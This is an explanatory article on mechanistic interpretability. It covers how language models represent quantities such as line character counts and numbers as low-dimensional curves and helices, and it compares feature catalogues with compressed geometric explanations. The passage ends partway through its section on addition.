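# How much of a language model's computation can be compressed into low-dimensional rules

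## Features, manifolds and what counts as a compressed explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network turns inputs into outputs by studying the numbers inside it. They mainly study large language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Source code is short because it consists of rules, and one line can handle a million different inputs. Current tools for interpreting language models tend to produce something much longer, a catalogue of separate parts.

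A catalogue of a model's features is sometimes longer than necessary. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a catalogue of ten million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that ten of them, which tracked how many characters a line of text already held, were pieces of a single curve. Researchers don't know how much of a whole model's description could be shortened this way, and they disagree about it.

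### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. Each layer in turn reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers carry information between token positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately.

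A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things.

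*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave what is still the usual explanation of how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network gives each concept its own nearly perpendicular direction, and the slight overlap, or interference, is tolerable if each concept appears rarely. The team trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were constantly present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the concepts were rare, the networks stored more than two, and a nonlinear step at the output filtered out much of the interference. The team said it was unclear how far this carries over to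 real networks.

To undo superposition, researchers train a second network, called a dictionary, to approximate each activation vector x (such as the residual stream at one position) as a sum x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the strengths z are zero. Training penalises both the error of the sum and the number of nonzero strengths. Each direction d is a feature and, if training goes well, is active on a recognisable kind of input. The simplest dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the vector it reads. Transcoders and crosscoders are related networks that link one part of the model to another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known example, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased this feature's strength, the model's text shifted towards the subject of the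 bridge.

Dictionaries are lossy. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), replacing GPT-4's activations with a dictionary of 16 million features made the model predict text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits fifty open questions in the field and records negative findings on six, including how many features a dictionary should have and whether its directions are the model's own.

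A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a known quantity from a model's activations. It can fail because the researcher picked the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes trained to identify discs as black or white were 62–75% accurate, while probes trained on the same network to identify them as "my disc" or "your disc" reached 99%.

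### Eight arcs and one circle

Suppose the days of the year are points on a circle, and eight features each respond to a 90-degree arc of it. The arcs' centres are 45 degrees apart, so nearly every date activates two features. Each feature is strongest at the centre of its arc and fades to zero at the ends, so the two active features and their relative strengths determine the date. A researcher who reads the features one by one will list eight detectors, including one for midwinter and one for late winter, although a single number, the angle, is enough to specify the date.

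The eight features form a feature family that tiles the circle. The circle is a manifold, a smooth shape of few dimensions on which the activations lie. Its intrinsic dimension is one because one number locates any point on it, even though the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. The formula (cos θ, sin θ) is a parameterization of the circle because it gives every point from the angle θ.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) report a shape of this kind in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. When they fed the dates of the year to an OpenAI text-embedding model, the resulting vectors lay in order around a bent loop. They also suggest why such curves bend through more dimensions than they seem to need. Each layer reads the residual stream through a linear operation, which can recover little more than the position itself from a flat arc. If the curve winds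 through extra dimensions, later layers can also read off squares, cubes and other functions of the position.

Real dictionaries seldom tile as neatly as the eight arcs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish tiling from compact capture, in which a few features span the whole shape and are active everywhere on it. In a language model they found a mixture of the two, with redundant features covering stretches of different sizes. How neatly features tile also depends on the variable. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), features tiled the depth of nested brackets cleanly, but for indentation and table rows they mostly picked out the value zero. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that the shapes meet the strict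 mathematical definition.

### What there is to compress

A short description might fit how a model represents a quantity, how it computes that representation from the input, or how later layers use it, and it can fit some of these without fitting the others. Suppose a model places the twelve months on a circle and answers questions such as which month falls six months after August. It represents each month as an angle, and the same half-turn gives the answer for all twelve. But the spelling of "August" doesn't indicate its place in the year, so the model has to store a separate entry for each month to get from the word to the angle. The circle therefore describes the representation and its use, but not how the model computes the angle from the word. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* makes a related point, calling a method for finding shapes "only half the battle" without an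 account of the operations on them.

An attractive plot isn't enough to show that a short description is right. Three relevant tests are reconstruction, intervention and formula.

The reconstruction test checks whether a few coordinates are enough to rebuild the representation. Researchers average the activations that share a value (for example, all those for Wednesday), fit a curve or surface through the averages, and measure how much of the original variance it recovers. But a curve that captures 95% of the variance may still miss what the model uses. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final residual stream of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and almost none of what the model uses to predict text. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally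 likely next tokens it is choosing among) from 29 to 269. Pushing the activations along the eight highest-variance directions moved the output about a fifth as far as random pushes of the same size.

This is a reason to ask for the intervention test, in which researchers change the coordinate and check that behaviour changes as the description predicts. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They fitted a curve through the average activations for each answer, then replaced the model's activation with points along that curve. As the point moved from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line between the same endpoints, it jumped between days that are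 not neighbours, and at times unrelated words became more likely than any day. Distances along the curve also matched distances between the model's output distributions, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, against 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the answer, but it shows little about how the model found the answer, because the researchers intervened at layer 28 of 32, when the model had probably done most of the computation.

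The formula test, whether one formula can replace the table of interactions between features, is the hardest to pass. If eight date features in one layer feed eight date features in the next, a full description lists 64 connection strengths. If the layers move the date forward by a month, a 30-degree rotation generates all 64. Gurnee and colleagues found a rotation of this sort in the line-breaking task. Their description with features was true but needlessly complicated, and they call the extra complexity of stopping at the table the "complexity tax". They also warn that finding such a formula is straightforward for known continuous variables but hard for concepts that nobody knows how to parameterize.

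Passing any of these tests supports an explanation only for the cases tested. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a mechanistic explanation as always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples.

### When a rule exists

Suppose 100 items are sorted into four classes. If the labels are arbitrary, writing them all out takes two bits per item, or up to 200 bits in total. This is a list explanation. If the items are instead ranked from 1 to 100 and each item's class is its rank divided by 25, rounded up, the description needs only the number 25 and the order of the four class names, which take about 11 bits. This is a rule explanation.

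Shuffling the labels removes the rule, though each class still has 25 members and the items keep their ranks. The label now changes about 75 times between rank 1 and rank 100 instead of three times, and writing down those changes takes more space than the plain list. Someone who has seen 80 of the ordered labels can fill in the other 20 with hardly a mistake, but with shuffled labels they will get only about one in four right. The shuffled list is a lookup table, because knowing some entries doesn't help with the others.

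Re-sorting the items until the classes line up again does not rescue the rule, because the new order encodes the labels and takes as many bits to store as the list did. The order has to come from a source other than the labels, and it has to add few bits to the description. If the items are names and the model must memorise the full ranking, that alone takes about 525 bits, and the short rule saves nothing unless the model also needs the ranking for other purposes. Some rules compress the labels only partly. A rule that is right for 90 items, together with a list of the ten exceptions and their classes, takes about 71 bits.

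Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, a broader notion than a direction in a dictionary. An interval of values then appears in the model as a curve, a circle of values as a loop, and a discrete set of m values as m points. A formula can still describe a discrete set, but only if its values have an order or distance that bears on the answer. The days of the week, for example, are seven separate points, and they form a cycle that matters for questions about dates.

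### Few rules or long lists

Many researchers describe what they find in language models as heuristic ensembles, collections of narrow pattern-detectors whose outputs add up to an answer without any general procedure. On the optimistic view, most of these detectors will turn out to be pieces of a few parameterized rules that the interpretability tools have split up. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* makes this case most directly. It argues that the world has structure, that text carries traces of it, and that training forces a limited number of parameters to capture those traces efficiently, so the structure reappears inside the model as shapes, which the tools then obscure. Its example is a curve of words that rhyme, or nearly rhyme, with "-ore". A dictionary had split this curve into 23 features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", legal party names and the geometry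 of triangles. On the sceptical view, much of what a model holds has no underlying parameter. Entities, facts and contexts are more like the shuffled labels, since which sport an athlete plays does not follow from any rank the athlete has.

Quemy found that six models needed 70–90% of the residual stream's width to predict the next token to within 5% of normal perplexity, with no sign that a small set of dimensions accounted for most of the performance. Rare tokens were the main reason: in GPT-2, 34% of tokens needed eight dimensions or fewer, while 39% needed more than 128. This high total is compatible with short descriptions of single variables. A model made of a thousand circles, each for its own topic, would also need most of its width, and Quemy could read the model's uncertainty about its next token from about six coordinates of the same activations. The high total is, however, evidence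 against a few such variables covering most of the text.

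## Counting characters to break lines: many features become one curve

Of the variables that language models track, researchers have the most complete short description of the number of characters in a line of text. Emails, source code, court rulings and scanned articles often have a fixed line width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict a newline (the invisible character that ends a line) when the next word won't fit. Unlike a person, who can see the edge of the page, the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has.

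Gurnee and colleagues picked the task because it occurs naturally in training text and models do it well. They wrapped varied prose at maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five, breaking only between words. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the newline a high probability in the right places at every width.

One of their test texts has a limit of 50 characters per line and stops partway through a line, after the 42 characters "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", the line reaches 46 characters, and no break is necessary. To get both cases right, the model needs the length of the line so far (42), the line width (50), the room left (8) and the length of the next word with its space (9 or 4).

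### From ten features to a curve

The team first drew an attribution graph, which shows how dictionary features excite or inhibit one another in producing a particular prediction. Two features active on the word "called" seemed to track position in the line, one between about 35 and 55 characters and the other between about 45 and 65. To find others like them, the team averaged every feature's activity at each character count, and found ten whose activity rose and fell smoothly as the count grew. Their active ranges overlap, so at most counts two features are active, as with the eight arcs of the year. The ranges also get wider at higher counts, as they do in the brain's representation of number.

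Ten might simply be the number that this dictionary happened to settle on. But dictionaries of other sizes learned features with very similar hills, so the team considers this division of the line "in some sense canonical". (A few count features did split further according to the line width, a complication that belongs with other context-dependent features.)

The team then analyzed the activations without the dictionary. They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran a principal component analysis on the 150 averages. This method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the next most, and so on. Six directions captured 95% of the variance, and within them the points formed a single twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three directions. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, although it winds through six dimensions.

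When the team rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The features are like the few anchor points a drawing program uses to approximate a smooth curve, and the model's activations also fill in the curve between them.

Probes recover the count only approximately. A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts it with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). That result fits a count stored along a straight line, but it also fits a curve that moves steadily in one direction while twisting in others. A classifier trained to pick the exact count from 150 options had a typical error of five characters. That is a large error when a single character can change the decision to break the line, as it does with "aluminum". Later layers estimate the count more precisely, and the curve bends more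 tightly in those layers.

### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be the simplest way to store a count, but it works poorly in a transformer. To keep 150 points on a line distinguishable, the last point has to lie much further out than the first, and transformers rescale their activations before each layer, which shrinks long vectors and brings the points back together. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep the counts distinct, but it would take 150 dimensions and lose the information that 42 is close to 43. The model needs an arrangement that makes nearby counts similar and distant counts dissimilar, in as few dimensions as possible.

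Gurnee and colleagues work out what such an arrangement looks like in a simplified case, with the counts spaced around a circle. Let δ be the angle between two counts. The desired similarity has a narrow peak at δ = 0 and is flat elsewhere, and any such function is a sum of waves:

s(δ) = a₀ + a₁ cos δ + a₂ cos 2δ + a₃ cos 3δ + …

Each wave needs two dimensions, because cos k(θ − θ′) equals cos kθ cos kθ′ + sin kθ sin kθ′, the dot product of two points on a circle. A sharp peak takes many waves. With only a handful of dimensions, the model can represent only the first few, and their sum has a wider peak with dips and bumps on either side. Signal engineers call this ringing. As a result, the model's representation of a count is similar to those of neighbouring counts, has negative similarity to those somewhat further away, and has slightly positive similarity to those beyond. Representations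 with these similarities lie on a rippled curve. The team found this pattern of similarities in the average activations, the probes and the feature directions.

Ripples also appeared in a simulation that involved no text. In it, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. The ripples therefore look like a general result of packing an ordered quantity into a small space. If so, they are weak evidence of anything specific to line breaking, but other researchers can look for the same shape.

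A second advantage of building a curve out of waves is that a single linear operation can slide the whole curve along itself. Rotating the first circle by ε, the second by 2ε and the third by 3ε moves every point forward by ε, and an attention head can do this in one step. No linear operation does this for an arbitrary wiggly curve of the same length. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to a sum of waves, which account for at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible choice of the same number of directions. The gap is partly due to the widening hills, which a pure sum of waves leaves out.

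### Rotating one curve against another

The model uses this sliding operation to detect the end of a line. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one. The larger a key's dot product with the query, the more the head attends to that position and copies from it. In wrapped text, the model represents the width of each line at the newline token that ends it, using a second curve with its own family of features.

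Gurnee and colleagues trained a second set of 150 probes for the line width and compared them with the character-count probes. In the residual stream, the probes for a count and a width are most similar when the two are equal, but even then their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. When the team passed both sets through the weights of a head identified in the attribution graph, the similarity rose to nearly 1 and peaked where the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no pattern. The team calls heads like the first one boundary heads. As a line fills to within a few characters of the limit, a boundary head begins to attend strongly to the previous newline, which gives later layers a signal that the line is nearly full.

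The head responds to the difference between count and width, so the same weights work for a 50-character line and an 80-character one. This makes it a rule in the sense of the previous section. With points on a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when count plus offset equals width. This would be impossible if each quantity were a single number, because the dot product would be their product, which keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak where the two match.

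A single boundary head can't determine how many characters remain, because its response rises and falls as the line fills and is therefore similar at two different distances from the end. According to the team, the first head they studied can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model has about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset. The first head's output changes most when there are 0–10 or 15–20 characters left, the second's at 10–20 and the third's at 5–15. Each head's output lies almost along a single direction, but the sum of their outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. These two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. After finding the first head, the team predicted that other heads must supply the missing curvature, and then found them. This successful prediction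 supports the geometric description better than the plots do.

### The decision to break

The space left on the line matters only relative to the length of the next word. In the attribution graph, the model combines the two late, in features that are active only if the predicted word would exceed the line limit. Other features have the opposite role: they are active when the word just fits, and they lower the probability of a newline.

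About 90% of the way through the model, the team averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining and each length of next token, from 1 to 15. The two quantities lay in nearly perpendicular directions, with only moderate curvature. With the characters remaining, r, on one axis and the token's length, w, on the other, w − r is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a single plane separates the cases where the token fits from those where it doesn't.

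On real text, this plane separated places where the line should break from places where it shouldn't with an AUC of 0.91. This means that, given a random place of each kind, it would rank the one where the line should break higher 91% of the time. The team attributes the errors to the simplicity of a three-dimensional classifier and to the model's wrong guesses about the next word. They also tested for a more general mechanism, in which the model would move the probability of every word that is too long onto the newline, but found no sign of one.

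### How the count comes about

How the model arrives at the count is the part of the study that compresses least well. The model starts from the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. When the team averaged these vectors by token length, the averages lay roughly on a circle. But each token's length is an arbitrary fact about the vocabulary, so the model still has to store the lengths that the circle organises, much as it has to store which angle belongs to "August".

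Attention heads in the first two layers then add up the token lengths. Attention influenced the count about four times as much as the MLP layers did, so the team set the MLPs aside. Each head attends to the last newline for the first s tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over up to r of the most recent tokens. Since a token has about four characters on average, a head that is still attending to the newline writes an estimate of about 4s characters. Once the newline gets no attention, the line must be at least s + r tokens long, and the head writes about 4(s + r). It then adds a correction if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. For one head the team describes in detail, s is about 4, so its first estimate is about 16 characters.

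A single head can do little more than roughly classify the line as short or long. The five most important heads in the first layer together reach an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97. Each head in the first layer writes along something close to a straight ray, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added. The rule has the same form for every head, with a couple of numbers specific to each, so it is still much shorter than a table of features. However, it is an approximation that combines several heads, and the team describes the mechanism as the most complicated in the study.

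### Testing the description

Gurnee and colleagues ran a crude and a precise version of the intervention test. In the crude version, they set the activations at one early layer to zero along the main directions of the count curve, and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. This test can mislead if the same directions also carry unrelated features. The team thinks this is unlikely here because the count is active at nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features in those directions.

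In the precise version, they returned to the "aluminum" text. They subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count, in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens. Making this swap inside the six-dimensional space was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar swap in the two dimensions for characters remaining also changed the prediction. The weekday experiment in Llama intervened near the end of the model, but the count swaps came early, before the model had compared the count with anything, so they are better evidence that later layers use the curve to work out the answer.

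The team also tried to make the model miscount. On other text, some of the counting heads sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead of the previous newline. This string appears in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, and where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the newline. When the team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text and kept the line lengths the same, the newline prediction broke down. They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most of them moderately lowered the newline's probability, originally 0.79, and left it as the top prediction. A few, nearly all of them related to code, such as ">>" and "}}", lowered it far more. The strings that drew the heads' attention most strongly tended to lower it the most. The trick also worked when the model was asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

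The "@@" result supports the mechanism, because the team predicted the failure from it. It also shows that the counting rule doesn't fully describe the heads, since a full description would have to cover git diffs and presumably other special strings. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, found a clearer case of the same problem by examining one of the line-width heads on ordinary text of all kinds. The head also links the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the parts of years, such as the "1" and "776" of 1776. In tests that swapped different years into the same sentence, the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years, a cut-off unrelated to counting characters. A short formula covers the head's role in computing line width, but its other two jobs need their own descriptions.

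### What the curve saves

In terms of directions, the saving is small. Ten count features become a curve in six dimensions, so the description loses four directions.

The geometric account shortens the description most for interactions between features. To describe a boundary head with features, a researcher has to list a connection strength for every pair of count feature and width feature. Gurnee and colleagues don't give the size of the width family, but if it also has ten members, one head needs 10 × 10 = 100 weights and a set of three needs 300. On the geometric account, each head needs only its offset, so the set needs three numbers. The hundred weights are also hard to interpret. One of them links "the current count is 35–50" with "the previous line was 40–60 characters long", and a researcher couldn't tell from this pair alone that it is one case of "slightly short of the width".

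The result is similar for the line-break decision. The room left on the line and the length of the next word can each take 15 values, which makes 225 combinations, and one plane separates those where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of the geometric account. An offset is only useful together with the two curves it applies to, and describing each curve means specifying its six directions and where the counts fall along them. (The feature description has a similar fixed overhead, with ten directions and ten hills in each family.) The offset is also approximate, because the hills widen at higher counts and a pure rotation doesn't reproduce that. A hundred to one is therefore the best case for a single head. But the curves only have to be described once, so the advantage grows with every further head or layer that uses them.

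### The complexity tax and its limits

Gurnee and colleagues present the features and the curve as two views of one object, because the count is determined by either the activities of the ten features or the position on the curve. The feature description requires a person to keep more in mind, and this difference is the complexity tax. Even with the tax, they regard any true and understandable description as a considerable achievement, especially since dictionaries produce one automatically.

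The researchers first tried to do without features, using only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They hadn't realised that the model represents the character count and the line width separately, or that the width appears only on newline tokens, and they were training probes for a straight line. They learned what to look for from the features. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the team could tell them apart only after testing them on synthetic text. Getting from these features to the short description took a great deal of human effort.

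Character count was also a favourable case, because researchers already know how to measure it and can generate unlimited text with known counts. The team doubts that the approach would carry over easily to concepts without an obvious parameter, and it takes a lot of researcher time even when it works. They suggest that other kinds of structure, such as hierarchies of features or large-scale patterns in the weights, might simplify the explanation where curves don't, but the study has no example of either.

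The choice of task also limits what we can conclude about the rest of the model. The researchers suspect that the mechanism was so clean because the model does the task so well, and they advise others to pick tasks that models do well. This is sensible advice for finding clear mechanisms, but it means that line breaking is close to a best case and a poor guide to the mechanisms behind the model's average behaviour.

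Several parts of the line-breaking task were described only in terms of features or remained unexplained. The largest is the prediction of the next word. Before the model can determine that "aluminum" won't fit, it has to identify element 13 as aluminum. The team explained this step entirely with features, including one for "say aluminum" that feeds into the break decision. The geometric account applies only once the word is represented as a length. The team also left open how the model handles words made of several tokens, where the length of the next token isn't the length of the word. They didn't establish how it combines the lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the width, which it could do by taking the longest line so far or by averaging recent ones. Nor did they explain how it handles documents whose width changes halfway through, or special cases like links, whose visible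 text is shorter than the source.

### Open-weight models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't check the result directly. Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated part of the study on models with public weights in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*. They wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters per line, measured how often each model's top prediction at the end of a line was a newline, and then looked for the character count in the activations.

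| Model | Newlines predicted | Count recovered by a linear probe (R², best layer) | Variance in top three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 79% |

The curve appeared in every model that could do the task, usually as a clean helix in three dimensions, while Haiku's curve takes six. In the Llama and Gemma-2 models, features with hill-shaped responses covered almost the whole line, and the space they span reproduced the curve closely. GPT-2 did badly at every size. Its largest version scored 20%, compared with 64% for the much smaller Pythia-410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matters more than scale.

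A compact curve does not guarantee that a model predicts newlines well. The count is as easy to read from the smaller Pythia model as from the larger one, and the curve is about equally compact in both, yet the smaller model predicts barely half as many newlines. It seems to represent the count but use it poorly, perhaps because the later steps of the comparison are missing or weak.

Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width and didn't intervene on the models, so their results concern only the representation. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added a causal test in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also found a helix for the character count, with three directions at layer 5 containing 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Removing those directions sharply increased line-breaking error at every width they tried, while removing three random directions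 had little or no effect. Neither study tested whether boundary heads rotate one curve against the other, whether several heads share the work through different offsets, or whether "@@" also disrupts line breaking in these models. Most of the compression comes from these parts of the account, and the evidence for them is still mainly from one model.

Some evidence suggests that the mechanism extends beyond line breaking. Todd and colleagues point to work by Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen on a countdown task that relies on similar helical circuitry. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* found that the pattern held only partly for other ordered quantities, such as indentation or the size of numbers.

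Todd and colleagues also tried to improve Llama's line breaks by changing its geometry. The original model's breaks missed the target width by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary training on correct line breaks reduced this error to 4.6. Training the model only to make its helix more regular, with no reward for correct predictions, reduced it to 7.3, which supports the claim that the shape matters. But when the team copied the cleaned-up helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes outside the three directions that describe the count.

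Those changes are likely in the estimate of the line width, which Gurnee and colleagues left unexplained. The original Llama model made its largest errors when it had seen only one to three earlier lines, missing by 32.9 characters on average. Ordinary training cut this to 6.8. With so few earlier lines, a model can count the current line's characters exactly and still break it in the wrong place because it has misestimated the line width. Todd and colleagues treated the character count as the task's only variable, so their experiments can't confirm this.

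## Adding numbers: a bag of heuristics or rotation on a helix

For line breaking, one team found both the list of features and the curve underlying it. For addition, two teams studied nearly the same models and published explanations that seem to conflict. One described thousands of neurons, each with its own narrow pattern, while the other described a single curve and one operation on it. If the curve accounts for the neurons, addition is a second case where compression works.

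### Thousands of narrow neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models memorise the answers to arithmetic problems or learn a general procedure. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, focusing on Llama 3 8B. Their prompts were bare problems with one of the four basic operators, such as "226 − 68 =". These models have a single token for each whole number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama 3 8B). The team kept operands and answers below that limit, so the model read each number as one token and produced the answer in one step.

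The team used activation patching to find which components mattered. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". A component mattered if this lowered the probability of 158 and raised that of 38. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from one of the numbers or the operator to the last position, the "=" sign. The MLP layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer at that position. When the team replaced the outputs of all the remaining components with their averages, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured by its score for the correct answer.

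The team then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 in each of the 16 later layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to keep performance high. That is about 3,200 neurons for addition. For each operator, about 45% of the important neurons mattered for that operator alone.

The researchers plotted how strongly each neuron fired for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed patterns a person can name. Range neurons fire when one of the numbers, or the result, falls in some interval. Remainder neurons fire, for example, when both numbers are odd. Other neurons respond to a pattern in the digits or to one exact value. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the tokens for those results.

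No single one of these neurons determines the answer, but together they can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, and another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both neurons, and a third that raises numbers from 140 to 160 is enough to put 158 ahead. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and it is a heuristic ensemble in the sense of the first section. They place it between memorisation and a true algorithm, because each neuron covers many problems but none covers the whole task.

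To check that the patterns didn't come from picking good examples, the team classified the neurons automatically. They compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems that fit each heuristic, and labeled the neuron with that heuristic if the overlap exceeded 0.6. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator fit at least one heuristic. The threshold is lenient, since a neuron can be labeled even if a third of the problems that activate it most don't fit the heuristic.

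Two ablation experiments tested whether the labels matter to the model's answers. In the first, the team silenced all the neurons with a given label. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the label, and by less on problems that didn't. A larger drop would have been surprising, because several kinds of neuron contribute to each answer. In the second experiment, the team therefore chose neurons separately for each problem, silencing those whose labels fit the numbers in the question. This reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons whose labels didn't fit. In Pythia, silencing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the team examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually over this period, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

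This is good evidence that the neurons produce the answers and that the labels roughly predict when each neuron matters. It is weaker evidence on whether the neurons are separate rules. The team chose the categories by looking at plots, and they acknowledge that human categories may not match the ones the model uses.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* by studying how a model represents a number. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

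In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, they found directions along which the representations of numbers repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Along another direction, the numbers from 0 to 99 lie in order on a nearly straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns, added a period of 100, and wrote the representation of a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

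C is a fixed matrix that turns the nine numbers in brackets into a residual stream vector. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine numbers contribute. With a single period, the points would lie on an ordinary helix. With four periods, the curve winds at four speeds at once, but its intrinsic dimension is still one. The formula replaces 100 separate vectors with the nine columns of C.

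To test whether the model uses this curve, the pair gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted a representation of the right one. This was the model's real activation, the point given by the helix formula, or the best reconstruction from nine principal components. The table shows how much each one raised the score of the correct answer, at the layer where the increase was largest.

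| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| solve x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation. It does better than the first nine principal components, even though no nine directions can capture more variance. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, inserting it had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. For division, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation, the helix does worse than the principal components, and they conclude that the representation of numbers probably contains more structure than their formula describes.

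### Working out 27 + 58

Each period T works like a clock face, with the number a at an angle of 360° × a/T, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. Earlier researchers had found this "Clock" algorithm in tiny transformers trained only on modular addition, in which the total wraps around at a fixed number. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that ordinary language models use it too.

On the face with period 10, 27 sits at 252° and 58 at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. The position of 5 is 180°, so the answer ends in 5. On the face with period 100, 27 sits at 97.2° and 58 at 208.8°. They add up to 306°, which is the position of 85.

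The period-100 face would be enough for this sum if it could be read exactly, but one unit on it is only 3.6°, so a small error turns 85 into 84 or 87. A unit on the period-10 face is ten times as wide. If the reading from the period-100 face may be off by 10° either way, about six candidates remain, and only one of them ends in 5. The faces with periods 2 and 5 add a check, since the answer must be odd and a multiple of 5. No face can distinguish 85 from 185, because all four periods divide 100. The straight-line part of the formula helps separate them.

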